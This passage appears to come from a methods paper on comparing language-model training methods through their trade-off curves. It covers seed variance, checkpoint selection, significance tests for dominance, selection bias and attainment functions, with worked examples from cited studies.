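### The user who needs only one model

Someone who plans to deploy one model may not need most of the curve. If they need 65% in maths and want as much retention as possible beyond that, they can compare the two curves at 65% and ignore the rest. Dominance is therefore sufficient for preferring a method but not necessary, because one method can be clearly better at 65% even if the curves cross elsewhere. Dominance also offers little to someone who downloads a finished model, because the equivalence assumes that people can pick from all of a method's models, and this person has only the one that the developer released.

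An evaluator comparing two training methods usually can't foresee the purposes for which other people will later use them. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015) make this point about reinforcement learning with several objectives in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*. How a user values different trade-offs may be unknown while the system is learning, so they want the algorithm to produce a set that contains a best solution for every possible valuation. Krishnamachari advises researchers to publish whole fronts for the same practical reason, so that readers can apply their own constraints.

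An evaluator can also make some assumptions about how people rate models without settling on a single rating. Zitzler and colleagues observe that the more an evaluator assumes about people's preferences, the more specific the conclusions become, but they hold only where those preferences apply. Restricting the range of performance levels is an assumption of this kind. If A dominates B at levels up to 70, then A serves everyone who gains nothing from performance above 70 at least as well as B does. Such a person values B's model at 74 as if it scored 70, so the earlier proof still applies. A lower limit on the range excludes anyone who would settle for a model below it. An evaluator who reports dominance between 50 and 70 is therefore assuming that users would reject a model below 50 and have no use for performance above 70. That might be reasonable for a tutoring program that only has to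 handle school exercises, but hardly for a model that competes on research mathematics.

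## How a method's trade-off curve is traced

The trade-off curve covers every model a method could produce, but a research team can train and test only some of them. The team can get operating points by repeating training with different settings, saving checkpoints during a run, changing how a finished model samples its answers, or averaging the weights of several models. The computation needed ranges from a full training run per point to nothing beyond testing, and each approach can miss part of the curve.

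### Separate training runs

The most direct approach is to train one model for each value of some setting, such as the penalty coefficient β or the weights on two rewards. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, trained models to solve problems with the help of a tool such as a Python interpreter. They rewarded both correct answers and sparing use of the tool, and repeated the training with five pairs of weights. A small model gave these results on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems:

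| Weight on accuracy | Weight on sparing tool use | Problems solved (%) | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 71.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 78.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 79.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 80.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 78.7 | 1.1 |

Four of the five runs ended within two points of each other, and none landed between 71.5% and 78.2%. To fill that gap, the team would have to train again with a weight of about 0.3 on accuracy. The run with the largest weight on accuracy adds nothing to the curve, because the run at 0.6 solved more problems with fewer calls. (The difference of 1.3 points is only six or seven problems, so it may be due to chance.)

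A sweep can also vary a setting that has little effect. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, used DPO to change how much a model favours a particular human value, such as security or power. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered the average gain on the targeted value only from 0.015 to 0.014. They took this as a sign that their results are robust, but someone tracing a curve this way would get nearly the same point from each training run. By contrast, the learning rate had a large effect on both learning and forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

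Even a dense sweep of reward weights can miss models that are not best under any weighting, like the balanced model in the previous section. Li and colleagues prove that the first stage of their method eventually finds every model that is best under some weighting, provided it tries weightings densely and comes close to the maximum for each. This guarantee doesn't cover the other models on the frontier, so their second stage ranks sampled answers by dominance and uses the weights only to order answers of equal rank.

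### Checkpoints of one run

Using checkpoints from a single run requires no extra training, only storage and testing. But they all come from one run, and other settings might produce better models that this run never reaches. A checkpoint from halfway through a run can also be worse than the final model of a run planned to end there, since many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end.

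Chen and Shen tested six checkpoints from each of two runs, one with DPO and one with SFT, that aimed to weaken a 4-billion-parameter model's preference for power. Before and after training, the model rated actions in everyday scenes on a five-point scale, and each action supported or violated some value. The gain measures how far the targeted value moved. The "tax" measures how strongly the shifts in different values correlate across scenes, so a low tax means that the values changed more independently. Bold figures mark efficient checkpoints, those that no other checkpoint of the same run dominates:

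| Checkpoint | DPO gain | DPO tax | SFT gain | SFT tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | **−0.005** | **0.122** | −0.081 | 0.124 |
| 120 | **0.120** | **0.126** | **0.029** | **0.112** |
| 160 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
| 240 | **0.125** | **0.131** | −0.028 | 0.124 |
| 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 | **−0.013** | **0.099** |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

The five efficient checkpoints come from early, middle and late in training, and neither run's last checkpoint is among them. DPO ended with a gain of 0.109 at a tax of 0.158, although its checkpoint 120 had a larger gain at a tax of 0.126. Anyone who compared only the final models would therefore overestimate DPO's tax. The full curves cross, because SFT has the lower tax at gains up to 0.029 and only DPO reaches larger gains.

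A repeat of the experiment might well select different checkpoints. When Chen and Shen resampled the scenes in related experiments that used prompts instead of training, the tax had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02, which is larger than several of the differences in the table. The tax is also an unusual side measure because it counts both welcome and unwelcome changes in other values.

### Changing a model after training

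A language model computes a score for each possible next token, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, which usually gives better but less varied text. Each temperature gives a different distribution over answers, so the same weights at two temperatures count as two models on the trade-off curve. A temperature sweep needs no training. Researchers also vary other sampling settings. For example, *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) sweeps min-p, which drops any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

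If a model loses an ability during training, such as writing code, changing the sampling settings won't restore it. A temperature sweep can therefore miss models that a gentler training run would have produced.

Averaging weights also produces new models without further training. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, trained a small Llama model once on preferences about helpfulness and once on preferences about verbosity. Each run changes the starting weights θ₀ by some amount Δ, and a new model can combine the two changes in any proportion:

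$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda_1\,\Delta_{\text{help}}+\lambda_2\,\Delta_{\text{verb}}$$

When λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1, this is a weighted average of the two trained models. Each of the two training runs took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor with ordinary DPO, or 3.5 hours with Erdogan's variant, and the resulting models could then be combined into any number of mixtures. Training on both sets of preferences together took about five hours per model, so eleven separate runs would have taken about 55 hours.

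But mixing two models' weights does not always mix their behaviour. When Erdogan raised λ₂ as far as 5, some of the ordinary DPO mixtures became much less helpful or changed behaviour abruptly. Mixtures changed more smoothly with the variant, which trains a linear approximation of the model in which weight changes have additive effects on the output. Even mixtures that change smoothly can perform worse than a model trained directly on both objectives.

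### Joining the points

The staircase in the definition is based only on models that have been trained. In the MATH500 results, the fewest tool calls made by any model that solves at least 75% of the problems is 0.8 per problem. A straight line between the two models that make the fewest calls, one solving 71.5% with 0.6 calls per problem and the other 78.2% with 0.8, would give about 0.7 calls at 75%.

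A developer could reach that point with the coin toss from the previous section, choosing one of the two models at random for each prompt. If the first model has operating point (p₁, s₁) and answers a share w of the prompts, the expected result is

$$\big(w\,p_1+(1-w)\,p_2,\;\; w\,s_1+(1-w)\,s_2\big)$$

Varying w from 0 to 1 traces the straight line, because accuracy and the number of tool calls are both averages over prompts. An evaluator who allows such mixtures for one method should allow them for the other too.

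The straight line slightly overstates the KL divergence. Choosing at random between two models gives a mixture of their answer distributions, and the mixture's divergence from the reference model is at most the weighted average of the two models' divergences. The difference is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, when KL divergence is defined with the natural logarithm.

For other measures, the line can greatly overstate how well a mixture performs. Suppose one model raises two values by similar amounts in every scene, another lowers both, and the small variations from scene to scene are independent. Neither model has a high tax in Chen and Shen's sense, because the shifts within each model are uncorrelated. If we choose between the models at random for each scene, both values rise in some scenes and fall in others, so the shifts correlate strongly and the tax is high. Chen and Shen's plot joins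 the efficient checkpoints with straight dashed lines, but the points along these lines don't represent models that mixing could produce.

### A traced curve is a lower bound

Since extra models never lower a method's curve, a traced curve is a lower bound on what the method can reach. To show that method A dominates method B, we would need an upper bound on B's curve, which no number of training runs can provide. If A's traced curve lies above B's, A may be the better method, or we may have missed B's best settings. When the curve plots reward against KL divergence, the exact solution of the penalised objective gives an upper bound in principle, but there is no comparable formula for side measures such as retained abilities.

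Erdogan's comparison shows how uneven the search can be. Erdogan carefully claims only that the new variant "dominates scalarized DPO across all hyperparameter configurations included in the plots". The plots include three sweeps of eleven mixtures for the new variant, but only three models for scalarized DPO, which were trained on both sets of preferences together and differ in learning rate. Erdogan did not vary the proportions of the two datasets, the obvious way to trace the older method's curve.

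The choice of settings can matter as much as their number. In one of Joshi and colleagues' comparisons, the SFT settings with the best new-task score caused severe forgetting. Other SFT settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined a claim that min-p sampling gives both better and more varied text than older samplers. One of the original experiments had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, which samples from the most likely tokens up to a total probability of p, and about ten times as many as for plain temperature sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own sweep on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using 31 temperatures and six values of the extra setting for each sampler that has one. To search each sampler equally, they repeatedly drew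 the same number of settings for each and compared the best scores. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others, although it did better on 2 of 12 models when they corrected the prompt format. Their benchmark sweeps took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, so even a method that needs no training can take a lot of computing to search properly.

The maths test measured only accuracy, but Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at human ratings of quality and diversity from the original team's second study. In that study's high-diversity setting, min-p beat its rivals at a temperature of 2. But min-p scored higher on both measures at a temperature of 1 than at 2, so nobody would choose 2, and a lead there doesn't raise the trade-off curve. Comparing methods at equal temperatures can therefore be misleading.

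A search may have been too narrow if the setting it picks lies at the edge of the range tested. *Control the Temperature* (2025) picks each sampler's settings by the area under its quality–diversity curve. For top-p it tests 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and picks 0.7, and for min-p it tests 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and picks 0.1. Both are the lowest values tested, so lower values might have done better.

### Who picks the best checkpoint

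The trade-off curve is an upper envelope built from the best model at each level of task performance, so tracing it requires a way to identify that model. When both measures come from tests with known answers, a developer can pick a checkpoint using one set of questions and report its scores on another, as Joshi and colleagues did for most of their tasks. Without the second set, picking the best of many noisy scores would make the method look better than it is.

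The assumption is much less realistic when the true reward is unobserved. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the method's score on the envelope would be 0.82, the true quality of the moderate-penalty model. But a developer who could see only the proxy would release the weak-penalty model, whose true quality is 0.47. Experiments with a "gold-standard" reward model have the same problem, because they show where the true reward peaks, which developers outside the experiment don't know.

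Several papers propose ways to choose a checkpoint without access to the true reward. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores checkpoints from the training logs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector finds signs of over-optimisation. With a standard reward model, stopping this way produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to answers from training with a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs based on their scores on separate tests, and reports that 98% of flagged runs were over-optimising, though only in simulation.

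An evaluator could fix a rule for selecting checkpoints in advance, apply it to every method, and plot the selected models next to the envelope. A method that dominates on the envelope might lose its lead among the selected models if its good checkpoints are harder to recognise.

### An early case: language GANs

Language researchers faced many of these problems in 2018, in a dispute over small models that wrote single sentences. The models are now only of historical interest, but the comparison is unusually well documented. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator writes text and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish that text from real text. Many language GANs used the discriminator's output as a reward for the generator. The rival approach was maximum-likelihood training, which raises the probability of real text, as pretraining does today. Supporters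 of GANs argued that maximum-likelihood models learn to continue real text but must continue their own text when they generate, so early mistakes could make the rest of the sentence worse.

Most early GAN papers reported only the quality of the text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that this establishes little. One standard test used artificial text from a known network and scored each model by how unlikely its sentences were under that network, so lower was better. The published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, and a maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40. Lowering the maximum-likelihood model's temperature from 1 to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50. At 0.001 it scored 4.58, better than any of the GANs, but it wrote practically the same sentence over and over.

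They proposed comparing models on quality and diversity across a sweep of temperatures. If we compare only one point from each model, and one has better quality while the other has more diversity, we can't tell whether the curves cross or one model dominates. Their "dominance" is functional dominance, with diversity as the performance level.

In sweeps by Caccia and colleagues, maximum-likelihood training beat the GANs they tested across the whole plotted range, on both artificial text and news sentences. It tied only with cooperative training, a related method without reinforcement learning, on the artificial text. They also found that the variety of a generator's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The GANs' apparent gains in quality may therefore have come largely from giving up variety, as happens when the temperature is lowered.

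Caccia and colleagues ran 300 trials to tune their own GAN, which combined improvements from several earlier papers, and only 50 to tune the maximum-likelihood model, which still did better. More tuning of the winner could only have widened its lead, so the usual worry that the losing method was tuned too little is weaker here, though it doesn't disappear.

Their choice of temperature range is easier to criticise. On the artificial text, they kept lowering the maximum-likelihood model's temperature until its advantage was evident, so the range depended partly on the result. In one of the tests on news sentences, they used a more neutral limit, stopping when the generated text was no more useful for training another model than a simple count of words. Temperature, which acts on one token at a time, was also an imperfect way to trace the curve. Discarding unlikely whole sentences gave slightly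 better results at high quality, but took exponentially longer as the standard for keeping a sentence rose. One GAN drew random noise before writing, so its output still varied at a temperature of zero, and they had to reduce that noise as well.

A year later, *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) complicated the result with ScratchGAN, a GAN trained without the maximum-likelihood phase that earlier GANs had relied on before adversarial training. The team repeated the temperature sweep with several measures. One was the Fréchet embedding distance, which turns real and generated sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the two distributions. ScratchGAN did slightly better than maximum-likelihood training on this measure across the sweep, but the maximum-likelihood model's text was more diverse on the scores that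 Caccia and colleagues had used.

Each method had an advantage on some of the measures. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had used the Fréchet distance to choose their best models, which favours ScratchGAN. The maximum-likelihood model did far better on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, with 42 against 154, but it is trained to minimise perplexity. BLEU, a popular score that counts short word sequences shared with real text, was also misleading. A simple model based on five-word sequences scored 20.67 on it, almost the same as real text at 20.73, although its sentences were very poor. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues concluded that no single measure was sufficient and that researchers should use several together. By that standard neither method dominated, because which one led depended on the measure.

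## What finite training runs can establish

The worked example of methods A and B treated every operating point as exact. Real operating points shift when a team repeats the training with another seed or tests the same model on other questions. Most were also selected by a search, which tends to favour points that scored well by chance. A claim that one method dominates another over a range of performance levels has to hold despite all of these errors, and a team can do only a limited number of runs to account for them.

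### Error from the test

A benchmark score depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain and on which answers the model happens to give. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two. The "data variance" V_q is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. The "prediction variance" V_a arises because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. With N questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

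$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_q+\frac{V_a}{K}\right)$$

Suppose a model solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its true score is 60%, V_q is 0.09 and V_a is 0.15. On 500 questions with one answer each, the standard error is 2.2 points. Taking 32 answers per question reduces it to 1.4 points, but getting it below 1.3 requires more questions, however many answers are taken for each.

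Many maths benchmarks are much smaller. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. They call this a standard deviation, but 30 right-or-wrong answers can hardly produce one above 9 points, so it is more likely a range. One model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains several papers had claimed for reward training were within the spread of the starting model's scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten test runs.

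Averaging over many answers per question does help. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers per question and tested fixed checkpoints under three sampling seeds. The standard deviation on the same 30 problems was only 0.7 to 1.2 points. But the choice of questions can still mislead. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, mentions a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

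### Error from training

For a claim about a training method, each training run is one independent observation. Testing a trained model on more questions makes its score more precise but doesn't show what the same method would have produced with another seed. Krishnamachari uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating measurements from a single run as independent observations, and gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and reports a sample size of a million. The packets share one network layout and one seed, so the student has only one independent observation.

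Suppose that each method has n runs and that all of them take the same N-question test. The variance of the difference between the methods' average scores is then

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{N}$$

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations between runs of the same method, and τ² is the variance across questions in one method's advantage over the other. Adding questions shrinks only the τ² term. With one run per method and σ = 2 points for both, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.8 points even with unlimited questions. A method that is truly 2 points better would score lower in about a quarter of these comparisons.

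Checkpoints from the same run don't count as extra runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of that run, so it groups its errors by run. Twenty checkpoints can trace a curve in fine detail, but an unlucky seed may shift the whole curve.

Recent papers find that seeds have fairly small effects in reward training for language models when the reward checks maths answers and the score averages several benchmarks. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points over three seeds, for GRPO and for its own method, VEPO. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 over six benchmarks, although their scores on AIME'24 alone ranged from 24.2 to 26.5. Scores vary more for models that act over many steps. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports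 that near-identical runs agree to within about 2 points and attributes most of the variation on single benchmarks to the test.

In some settings, results vary far more between runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) withdraws a claim from its own earlier draft, which rested on one run that succeeded in none of 14 attempts. Over five seeds, the same training gave success rates from 0.00 to 0.86. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on randomly assigned rewards. They ran one condition 16 times, starting from an accuracy of 13.5%. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run gained 66.5 points, reaching 80.0%, so the other 15 must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards are an extreme case, but this example shows that a single run can account for most of the average gain even over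 16 runs.

The spread also differs between measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Accuracy varied more between seeds than under any change of data or recipe the paper tested, but the length of the model's working and the language it used hardly varied between seeds. A team therefore needs to estimate the spread separately for each measure, and three runs give a poor estimate. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it.

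Running both methods with the same seeds can remove some of the noise. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compared two robot-control models over five seeds:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffVLA (% success) | 79.8 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 79.5 |
| OFT (% success) | 79.0 | 75.5 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| EffVLA's lead (points) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

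A seed that was bad for one model was bad for the other too. If we ignore the pairing, the average lead of 1.1 points is smaller than its one-sided 95% margin of about 1.6, so we can't rule out chance. Analysing the five paired differences reduces the margin to about 0.4, well below the lead. Pairing may help less in on-policy training, because two methods that start from the same seed soon learn from different answers. It still seems to have helped in the comparison of GRPO and VEPO, where VEPO's leads with the smaller model were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points.

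Running more seeds makes a result more precise for one starting model, but doesn't show whether it holds for another. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained two models on random rewards and tested them on MATH500. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 40.8% to 57.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 32.5% to 26.8%. A claim of dominance therefore has to name the starting model and the task, unless the comparison covers several of each.

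### From a few levels to a whole range

The trade-off curve defined earlier includes every model a method could produce, even those from lucky seeds, so a team's estimate of it can only rise as the team runs more seeds. The curve that one sweep typically gives is a more useful target. For each seed, the team trains at all the chosen settings, draws that sweep's staircase and reads off its height at each performance level of interest, then averages these heights over seeds. No individual curve rises as performance increases, so the average curve doesn't either. Below, f_A and f_B are these average curves.

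A team can compare the curves at only a few levels, but the claim covers every level in between. Fortunately, curves that never rise make it possible to settle a whole interval with one comparison. If f_A(p₂) is at least f_B(p₁), where p₁ is the lower level and p₂ the higher, then

$$f_A(p)\;\ge\;f_A(p_2)\;\ge\;f_B(p_1)\;\ge\;f_B(p)\qquad\text{for every } p \text{ from } p_1 \text{ to } p_2$$

The outer inequalities hold because neither curve rises. The team checks the middle one, which means that A retains at least as much at the top of the interval as B does at the bottom. B therefore can't be ahead anywhere inside the interval.

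In the example, A retains 68 at level 60 and B retains 66 at level 50, so A leads at every level from 50 to 60. A retains 62 at level 70 and B retains 60 at level 60, so A also leads from 60 to 70. Together, these staggered comparisons establish that A dominates B from 50 to 70, and A's lead is strict throughout that range because it is strict in both comparisons.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With measurements at 50 and 70 alone, the only staggered comparison is A's 62 against B's 66. It fails, although A is ahead at every level. The reason is that a staggered comparison has to absorb whatever A loses between the two levels:

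$$f_A(p_2)-f_B(p_1)\;=\;\big[f_A(p_1)-f_B(p_1)\big]\;-\;\big[f_A(p_1)-f_A(p_2)\big]$$

A leads by 4 at level 50 and loses 2 by level 60, so the staggered gap is 2. It leads by 8 at level 60 and loses 6 by level 70, so the gap is again 2. When A's curve falls gradually, spacing the levels more closely makes these losses smaller. Closer spacing doesn't help in the example because both curves drop just above level 60. However close the levels are, A's value of 62 just above level 60 has to exceed B's value of 60 at level 60.

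### How many seeds the example needs

Suppose that the height of each curve varies between seeds with an estimated standard deviation s of 2 points, and that each method has n seeds. Without pairing, the one-sided 95% margin on a difference between two average heights is

$$t_{0.95,\;2n-2}\;\cdot\; s\,\sqrt{2/n}$$

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. For five seeds it is 1.86 and the margin is about 2.35. For seven seeds the margin is about 1.9. A comparison passes if the observed gap exceeds the margin:

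| Comparison | Observed gap | Five seeds | Seven seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 50 | 4 | passes | passes |
| Both at 60 | 8 | passes | passes |
| Both at 70 | 12 | passes | passes |
| A at 60, B at 50 | 2 | fails | passes |
| A at 70, B at 60 | 2 | fails | passes |

With five seeds, the team can say that A is ahead at task performance levels of 50, 60 and 70, but it has not ruled out that the curves cross between those levels. With seven seeds, it can say that A is ahead across the whole range.

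If the true gap is 2, a team planning to use seven seeds would still have only a slightly better than even chance of passing each staggered comparison, because the observed gap will be smaller than 2 about half the time. An 80% chance of passing a given comparison requires about 13 seeds per method, and the chance of passing both would be lower than 80%.

A study should also fix the number of seeds beforehand. Running five seeds, failing to show dominance and then adding two more creates a second chance of a false positive, which raises the error rate above 5%. Some tests stay valid however often the data are checked, but *Betting on Bets* (2026) concludes that their usual building block can't be expected to work for confirming a closely related kind of dominance, between probability distributions.

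The calculation also assumed that the models' task performance does not vary between seeds. In the example, A's middle model performs at exactly 60. If its performance varies, it will fall below 60 in about half of the seeds, and in those seeds the curve's height at 60 will be 62 instead of 68. The average would then be about 65, below B's 66 at level 50. A team can avoid this by setting the levels a few points below the models' usual performance. Levels of 47, 57 and 67 give the same staggered gaps of 2 as before and leave some room for variation.

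### What has to pass

Plotting two curves with error bars and finding no level at which B is significantly ahead does not establish that A dominates, because weak experiments make this result more likely. With one noisy run per method, no difference is significant at any level, so by this test each method would appear to dominate the other.

Economists had the same difficulty in comparing income distributions. One distribution dominates another if, for every income z, its share of people at or below z is no larger than the other's. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, observe that most tests had started from the hypothesis of dominance and looked for evidence against it. Such a test can't establish dominance, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it unless the test was powerful. They start instead from the hypothesis of non-dominance,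 so that rejecting it leaves only dominance. Many comparisons will be inconclusive, for instance when A is far ahead at most levels but barely ahead at one.

We can reject non-dominance only if every required comparison passes its test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) explains this logic using the example of a buyer who needs upholstery fabric that meets separate standards for strength, colourfastness, flammability and so on. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

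This procedure doesn't need a correction for the number of tests. Suppose the fabric is too weak to be acceptable. The buyer can accept it only if it passes the strength test, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can't raise that figure. The same holds for training methods. If B is actually level or ahead in one of the required comparisons, dominance can be falsely claimed only if that comparison passes by luck. Berger's proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent, which matters here because heights read from the same runs are correlated.

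Each extra comparison reduces the test's power because it adds another chance to fail. The test can also only establish dominance over the whole range chosen in advance. If one comparison fails, the team can't drop that level and claim dominance over the rest at the same 5% error rate.

Simultaneous confidence bands let readers pick out the levels where A leads after seeing the results, because the margins are set so that, with 95% confidence, the limits at all levels hold at once. The simplest construction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% chance of error by the number of comparisons. For two comparisons with seven seeds, the margin grows from 1.9 to 2.3, so the staggered gaps of 2 no longer exceed it. For ten comparisons with five seeds, the margin is 4.2, which is more than A's same-level lead at 50. A team that searches many levels for one where B is ahead also needs a correction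 of this kind before claiming that the curves cross.

Near-ties cause a different problem. If two methods perform equally well at some level, a comparison there passes only 5% of the time, however many runs the team adds. *QLPO* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that encourages shorter answers. With three seeds and a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 69.0% for QLPO and 68.7% for GRPO, and average answer length fell from 9,256 with GRPO to 6,753 with QLPO. Applying the formula above to the reported standard deviations gives a margin of about 1,700 on length, well below the reduction of about 2,500. On accuracy the margin is about 0.8 points, so QLPO could be half a point worse. The data therefore support the claim that QLPO gives shorter answers at a loss of no more than one point of accuracy, but they don't establish that it does so without any loss. Such a tolerance is legitimate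 if the team states it in advance and can explain why users wouldn't mind.

### Why the range has to stop short of the ends

Davidson and Duclos also prove that a test can't establish dominance over the full range of two continuous distributions. At the lowest possible income, nobody in either population has less, so the two curves are equal there and neither can be significantly ahead. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the test statistic at the lowest income in the sample is about 1 whatever the sample size, and it would have to exceed 1.64 to establish dominance. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) attributes the difficulty to the tails of a distribution, where very small changes can create or destroy dominance.

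Trade-off curves are also hard to compare at both ends. Up to the reference model's performance, the two curves can coincide, as they did in the earlier example that included that model, so a test that requires their heights to differ there would nearly always fail. Only some runs reach the highest performance levels, so the estimated height there depends on one or two lucky runs. A testable range starts above the reference model's performance and ends at a level that most runs of both methods reach.

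That still leaves some choice about where the range ends. Davidson and Duclos suggest holding one end fixed, moving the other outwards, and reporting the longest range for which the test still rejects non-dominance. They compare the resulting limit to the end of a confidence interval. The limit moves outwards as the sample grows, so it reflects how informative the data are, whereas a range based on what users need doesn't depend on the sample. Reporting both ranges lets readers see whether the evidence covers the levels that matter to them.

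### Selection bias

The analysis so far assumes that the models were chosen before anyone saw their test scores, but teams often report the best of many checkpoints. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors above their true accuracy. On the 500-question test above, where the standard error is 2.2 points, the best of ten checkpoints with a true accuracy of 60% would score about 63.4% on average.

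Checkpoints tested on the same questions share some of their error. The shared part doesn't affect which one scores highest, so the figure of 1.54 applies only to the part that differs between them. A trade-off curve is still prone to this bias at every level, because its height is by definition the best of several scores. A model can also qualify for a level through a lucky performance score.

The bias favours the method with the larger search. Among equally good models, the best of three scores 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of ten scores 1.54 too high. On the 500-question test, a method with ten models would seem about 1.5 points better than an identical method with three. Equal search budgets remove this advantage only if both methods are equally noisy. If one has a standard deviation of 3 points and the other of 1, picking the best of ten overstates the first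 method's score by 4.6 points and the second's by 1.5.

An equal budget has no obvious definition. SDFT has an extra setting, which controls how quickly the teacher copy follows the student, so twenty trials cover its options more thinly than SFT's. Teams can count trials or computing time, and the two measures may favour different methods. Either way, readers need the full list of settings tried.

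Reporting scores on questions not used for selection removes the bias that comes from the test questions, because the lucky errors don't recur. Joshi and colleagues made an exception for their tool-use benchmark, which has only 97 examples. Splitting it would have made both halves too noisy, so they selected and reported on the same examples. They also repeated their analysis using the full evaluation sets for both selection and reporting, and reached the same conclusions, which suggests that the bias was small in their case.

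Testing on new questions doesn't correct for choosing a lucky seed. If a team trains ten seeds and keeps the best one, a fresh test gives an unbiased score for that model but still overstates how well the method typically performs. The team can avoid this by using the search only to choose settings, then training again at those settings with new seeds. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) cites Agarwal and co-authors (2021), among others, for the finding that seeds, test procedures and search budgets can change the conclusions of a reinforcement learning study.

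### Attainment functions

Averaging across runs is not useful at a level that some runs never reach, because the curves for those runs equal minus infinity there. Suppose four of five runs of method A have heights of 64, 63, 62 and 60 at level 70, and the fifth never reaches 70. Leaving out the fifth run would overstate the method's performance, but including it makes the average minus infinity regardless of the other four heights.

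Researchers who compare randomised search algorithms use the empirical attainment function instead. For each pair of requirements, it gives the share of runs that meet both:

$$\alpha_A(p,s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{A,i}(p)\ge s\big]$$

Here f_{A,i} is the curve from run i, or from seed i's sweep, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, three of the five runs perform at 70 or better and retain at least 62, so α_A(70, 62) = 0.6. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (2024) applies the same idea to one objective and a budget by counting the runs that reach a given value within a given time.

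*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) shows how to draw the frontier that at least half of the runs attain, or a quarter, or any other share. With an odd number of runs, the half-attained frontier is the median of the individual curves at each level. In the example, this median passes through 62 at level 70, even though one run never reached that level. The median never rises as p increases, so the staggered comparisons also work for it, but the margin for an average does not.

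Attainment functions also allow a stricter claim. If α_A is at least as high as α_B at every pair of requirements, then whatever minimums a user sets on the two measures, a single run of A is at least as likely as a single run of B to meet them. This probability is what matters to a developer who can afford only one run. It can be hard to see from the average, as in Mao and colleagues' experiment, where most runs gained almost nothing.

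With few seeds, such shares are very coarse. If A succeeds in five of five runs and the other method in one of five, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, supports the conclusion at the 5% level that A is more likely to meet the requirements. Five against two is not enough, nor is four against one. *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) describes a test by Fonseca and colleagues that compares two whole attainment functions. A significant result shows that the methods differ, but not that one dominates the other, since their curves could cross.

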